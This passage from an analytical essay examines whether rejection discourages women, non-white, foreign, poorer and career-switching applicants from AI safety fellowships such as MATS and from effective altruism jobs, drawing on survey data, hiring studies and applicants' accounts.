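Women's rising share of MATS applicants suggests that fewer women are holding back from applying, or at least that the program now reaches more of them. Among applicants whose gender was known, the number of women rose from 126 in cohort 7.0 to 430 in cohort 10.0, while the number of men rose from 377 to 918. According to the anonymous site, its data cannot show whether MATS or a change in the wider field caused the rise in women's share.

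The 31% in cohort 10.0 is also slightly higher than women's share of two groups MATS might recruit from. Women made up about 26% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey, and Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, puts their share of the world's science and technology workforce at 28%. Neither figure is a good benchmark for how many women could do the work, since both groups may already have lost women for similar reasons.

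The 2019 EA Survey asked members what kept them from getting more involved. Women chose a shortage of suitable jobs more often than any other barrier, while men most often chose having no close friends in the movement, with jobs second. Women were also more likely than men to say that effective altruism was elitist, not diverse or not welcoming. The respondents were still involved, and none of these answers is about being rejected, but they may help explain why some women might not apply.

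There is weak evidence from a later survey that women also leave sooner. In 2024, respondents who had joined recently included more women than those who had joined in the movement's early years. The analysts said this could mean that the movement now recruits more women or that women leave at a higher rate. Women's overall share has stayed between 26% and 30% since 2018. Recruiting more women should by itself have raised that share, so faster departures are plausibly part of the explanation. Changes in who answers the survey could produce the same pattern, and the figures don't show why people left.

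### Do women stop sooner after a rejection?

In other job markets, several studies have found that they do. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo (2017), in *Leaning Out*, examined whether people would consider another job with a company that had turned them down. They did three studies:

1. They used a British search firm's records of more than 10,000 people. According to a brief from the Institute for Gender and the Economy, *Leaning out*, they looked at people who had considered several jobs through the firm, and checked whether those with a past rejection from a company would accept an interview there again.
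2. They surveyed executives about a time when they had interviewed for a job they wanted and did not get it, and asked how fair the process had been.
3. They gave executives the profile of a job applicant, told them that the applicant had either got the job or not, and asked about fairness and belonging.

In the search firm's records, rejection made both men and women less willing to return, but London Business School's *How to stop women leaning out* reports that the effect was more than 1.5 times as strong for women. The survey and the experiment suggested that this was because women are a minority in senior management, so a rejection made them doubt that they belonged there. They then gave more weight than men to fair treatment and were more likely to think the company had treated them unfairly. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo did not find that women were more averse to risk or had lost confidence.

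These executives avoided one company and could still apply to its competitors, so in the terms used here they may have been displaced without being discouraged. AI safety has fewer employers and programs, so an applicant who avoids one of them loses a larger share of the available options.

Tiantian Yang, Jiayi Bao and Ming Leung studied work closer to technical AI safety, analysing 700,000 applications for more than 200,000 freelance jobs on an online marketplace between 2000 and 2012. According to Knowledge at Wharton, women who failed to get IT and programming jobs were less likely than men to reapply and cut back their job search more. They were also more likely to look for work outside technology, and many stopped looking altogether. In writing and translation, where women are common, men and women reacted alike.

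*Approaching or Avoiding*, another version of the paper, reports that success also had a stronger effect on women, who were more likely than men to seek similar work after getting a job. Because most applications fail, the discouraging effect of rejection outweighs this and women leave sooner. If the same is true of AI safety, a small early success, such as a place on a short course, might do more to keep women in the field than to keep men.

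Yang and her colleagues attribute the gap to women's lower confidence in fields associated with men, while Brands and Fernandez-Mateo attribute it to doubts about belonging and fairness. If the problem is confidence, programs should tell applicants who narrowly missed out that they came close, but if it is fairness, they should tell everyone they reject how they chose. Yang recommends clear criteria and publishing the number of applicants, which might help with both. In a trial at a staffing company by Bapna and colleagues, the gender gap in reapplying almost disappeared with some rejection messages, which suggests that wording matters.

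### How much would this change the applicant pool?

*Reject and Resubmit* (Fernandez-Mateo, Rubineau and Kuppuswamy, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a selection process that people can enter repeatedly, and applies it to three real settings. The gender gap in reapplying substantially reduced women's share of applicants in some settings and made almost no difference in others. The effect was larger when the rejection rate was high, because more people had to decide whether to try again.

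A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that 1,000 new people apply in each round, 300 of them women, and the program rejects 94% of applicants, as MATS did in summer 2026. After each rejection, 30% of men and 20% of women apply to the next round. Eventually, about a quarter of the applicants in each round have applied before, close to the 26% at MATS, and women make up 27.5% of applicants instead of 30%. If the program rejected only half its applicants, women would make up 28.8%.

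So in this example, even a large gap in reapplying lowers women's share by only two or three percentage points, but the program receives nearly 50 fewer applications from women each round than it would if they reapplied as often as men.

Nobody appears to have published how many of the 567 returning applicants to MATS in summer 2026 were women. MATS could work this out, because its application form asks about both gender and earlier applications. For now, the outside studies make it plausible that AI safety loses more women than men after a rejection, but they do not show it.

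Brands and Fernandez-Mateo warn that inviting more women to apply can backfire if the company ends up rejecting more of them. At MATS, 112 applicants known to be women did not pass in cohort 7.0, and 400 did not pass in cohort 10.0. This is a reason to pay attention to what happens after a rejection while continuing to invite women to apply.

### Ethnicity

The best evidence on ethnicity is the 2019 EA Survey, in which white and non-white respondents did not differ significantly in the barriers they chose. Only about 340 of the 1,756 people who answered the question were not white, so a difference of up to about five percentage points on any one barrier could have gone undetected.

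The survey also grouped together people in very different circumstances. A programmer of Asian descent in California and a student in Lagos would both count as non-white, though only the student would need a visa to work in the United States. A reader asked whether the analysts had accounted for where people lived, since non-white members might live further from the main conferences.

Between 2018 and 2024, the non-white share of EA Survey respondents rose from about 17% to 25%. In 2024, non-white respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their main way of doing good was building skills for later (34.5% against 23.5%), and less likely to rely on donations. People who are building skills presumably apply for more courses, fellowships and first jobs, so a larger share of non-white members may be rejected even if every employer treats them fairly. The anonymous site's figures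 on ethnicity at MATS are not enough to tell, because most groups are small and many answers are missing for cohort 9.0.

### Credentials and career stage

Some applicants believe that employers in the movement favour graduates of elite universities, and Michaels heard the same in her interviews. Elite degrees are common among members. In the 2024 EA Survey, almost 80% of the people who named a university had attended one in the world's top 200, and almost 30% of respondents had attended one in the top 25. The movement did much of its early recruiting at such universities, so these figures do not show that employers prefer their graduates. Several applicants who gave accounts had excellent credentials and still failed. Ávila, who was rejected 18 times, described their own résumé as great for somebody early in their career.

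*Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer*, a forum post about one hiring round, comes closest to a direct test. Among the 85 applicants, formal qualifications had almost no correlation with getting an offer. People with substantial experience, some of it at prestigious employers, often failed, while some with little experience or formal education did well. The post was partly meant to reassure people who don't apply because they expect to fail.

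One hiring round for one job produces so few offers that even a strong link between formal education and getting an offer would be hard to detect. The applicants with little formal education may also have applied only because they were unusually good programmers. And programming is easy to test with a take-home task, while employers filling a policy or management job may have to rely more on a candidate's background.

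The available figures for AI safety fellowships describe who applies, not who gets in. A table on the anonymous MATS site shows that from cohort 6.0 to 9.0, the share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28%, while the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. The site nevertheless claims that applicants are slowly becoming less formally qualified. This claim seems to rest on the 8% doctoral share in cohort 10.0, but a quarter of that cohort's applicants are missing from the table. If all of them had doctorates, the share would be 33%, so it could have risen or fallen since cohort 9.0.

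MATS's formula for scoring empirical applications puts career switchers at a disadvantage. Because of the multiplier for experience in a distant field, a switcher with perfect marks for everything would get 80% of the maximum. A switcher therefore has to be better than other applicants to score the same, though the multiplier may sensibly predict who will do well in a ten-week program. No published figures show how many experienced people the rule excluded.

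Experienced newcomers are becoming more common in the movement as a whole. Early members got involved at an average age of around 25, compared with around 28 for recent members. Job seekers in Michaels's survey named the need to switch fields as a barrier more often than any other. Neither finding shows whether switchers are more likely than graduates to give up after a rejection. Switchers may give up more easily because they have more to fall back on, but that is a guess.

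### Country and visas

The only figures on visas are Muehlhauser's for the 2018 Open Philanthropy round. In that round, 40% of all applicants needed a visa, compared with 30% of the 58 best performers. Applicants who needed a visa were about two-thirds as likely as the others to reach the top group, though with only 58 people in that group, chance could explain the gap.

Visa problems stop other applicants before an employer can judge them. In the 2019 post *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, the applicant spent four hours on an application to the nonprofit Ought before giving up because of visa problems, and much longer reading about the rules. *My mistakes on the path to impact* also describes missing out on a trial at Open Philanthropy for lack of a visa.

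Members in Africa report more obstacles. In *Reflections on some experiences in EA*, NatKiilu (2024) describes herself as a young African woman early in her career who lives in Africa and has been involved since 2021. She had missed "enough opportunities" in the movement solely because of visas. Few of its organisations hire in Africa, and competition for the jobs is strong. As a student in a country with high unemployment, she had focused on these organisations, and she then found that her experience did not appeal much to other employers.

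One applicant did four or five work tests in ten months and came close to getting a job, but did not get one. She enjoyed the tests, learned from them and felt more confident afterwards, having struggled with impostor syndrome, especially in places where she was in a minority. She complained about feedback and suggested that employers sort rejected candidates by their main weakness and send each group general advice, which would help people who have no contacts to ask informally.

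In *I Am Not a Good Fit*, Nigerian microbiologist Nnaemeka Emmanuel Nnadi (2025) describes helping to set up Nigeria's first bank of phages, viruses that infect bacteria and can treat infections when antibiotics fail. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both turned him down. He explained that most funders want preliminary data, which he could not produce without funding, and that foreign collaborators often wanted to take his samples and analyze them abroad. He concluded that he was not a good fit for the movement and perhaps needed to look elsewhere.

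Nnadi was discouraged from effective altruism but kept doing useful work. He was still running the phage centre with money from other funders, and was starting to develop vaccines. After some friendly replies, he wrote that he still hoped to contribute within the movement. He works in biology, not AI. AI safety applicants in Nigeria may face the same obstacle, but his case does not show that any of them left.

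*Reflections on bottlenecks facing potential African EAs*, by a community builder in Nigeria, is one of the few descriptions of people who never apply. Some members lacked time, a reliable internet connection or a visa for training abroad. Others thought only senior people could work on such large problems. Fear of rejection also played a part, and one member described at a retreat how it had affected his choices. The post gives one organiser's impressions and no numbers.

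### Money

Long searches favour people with savings, as one person who had relied on theirs acknowledged in the replies to the 2019 post. They also suspected that poorer people might lose their commitment to the movement if they realised they could not afford to compete for the most highly recommended jobs, but called this speculative and could not give an example. Another commenter in the same thread said that the hiring process strongly favoured elite and privileged applicants, and someone with a degree from an American state university felt at a slight disadvantage despite being privileged in most other ways.

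Paying applicants for work tests helps. Payment made NatKiilu feel secure, since she had to set other projects aside to prepare. But it is expensive for small employers. At $20 an hour, a three-hour test costs $6,000 for 100 applicants and $72,000 for 1,200. Ávila suggested a cheaper approach, starting with a short form and saving long tasks for later rounds. If only a tenth of applicants will reach the second round, a first-round task of several hours wastes everyone else's time.

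None of this shows how many people without savings gave up. The 2024 EA Survey had no questions about income or financial security. A reader proposed adding both, partly because newcomers could not tell whether the career advice they got assumed money they did not have. The analysts agreed the questions would be interesting to include.
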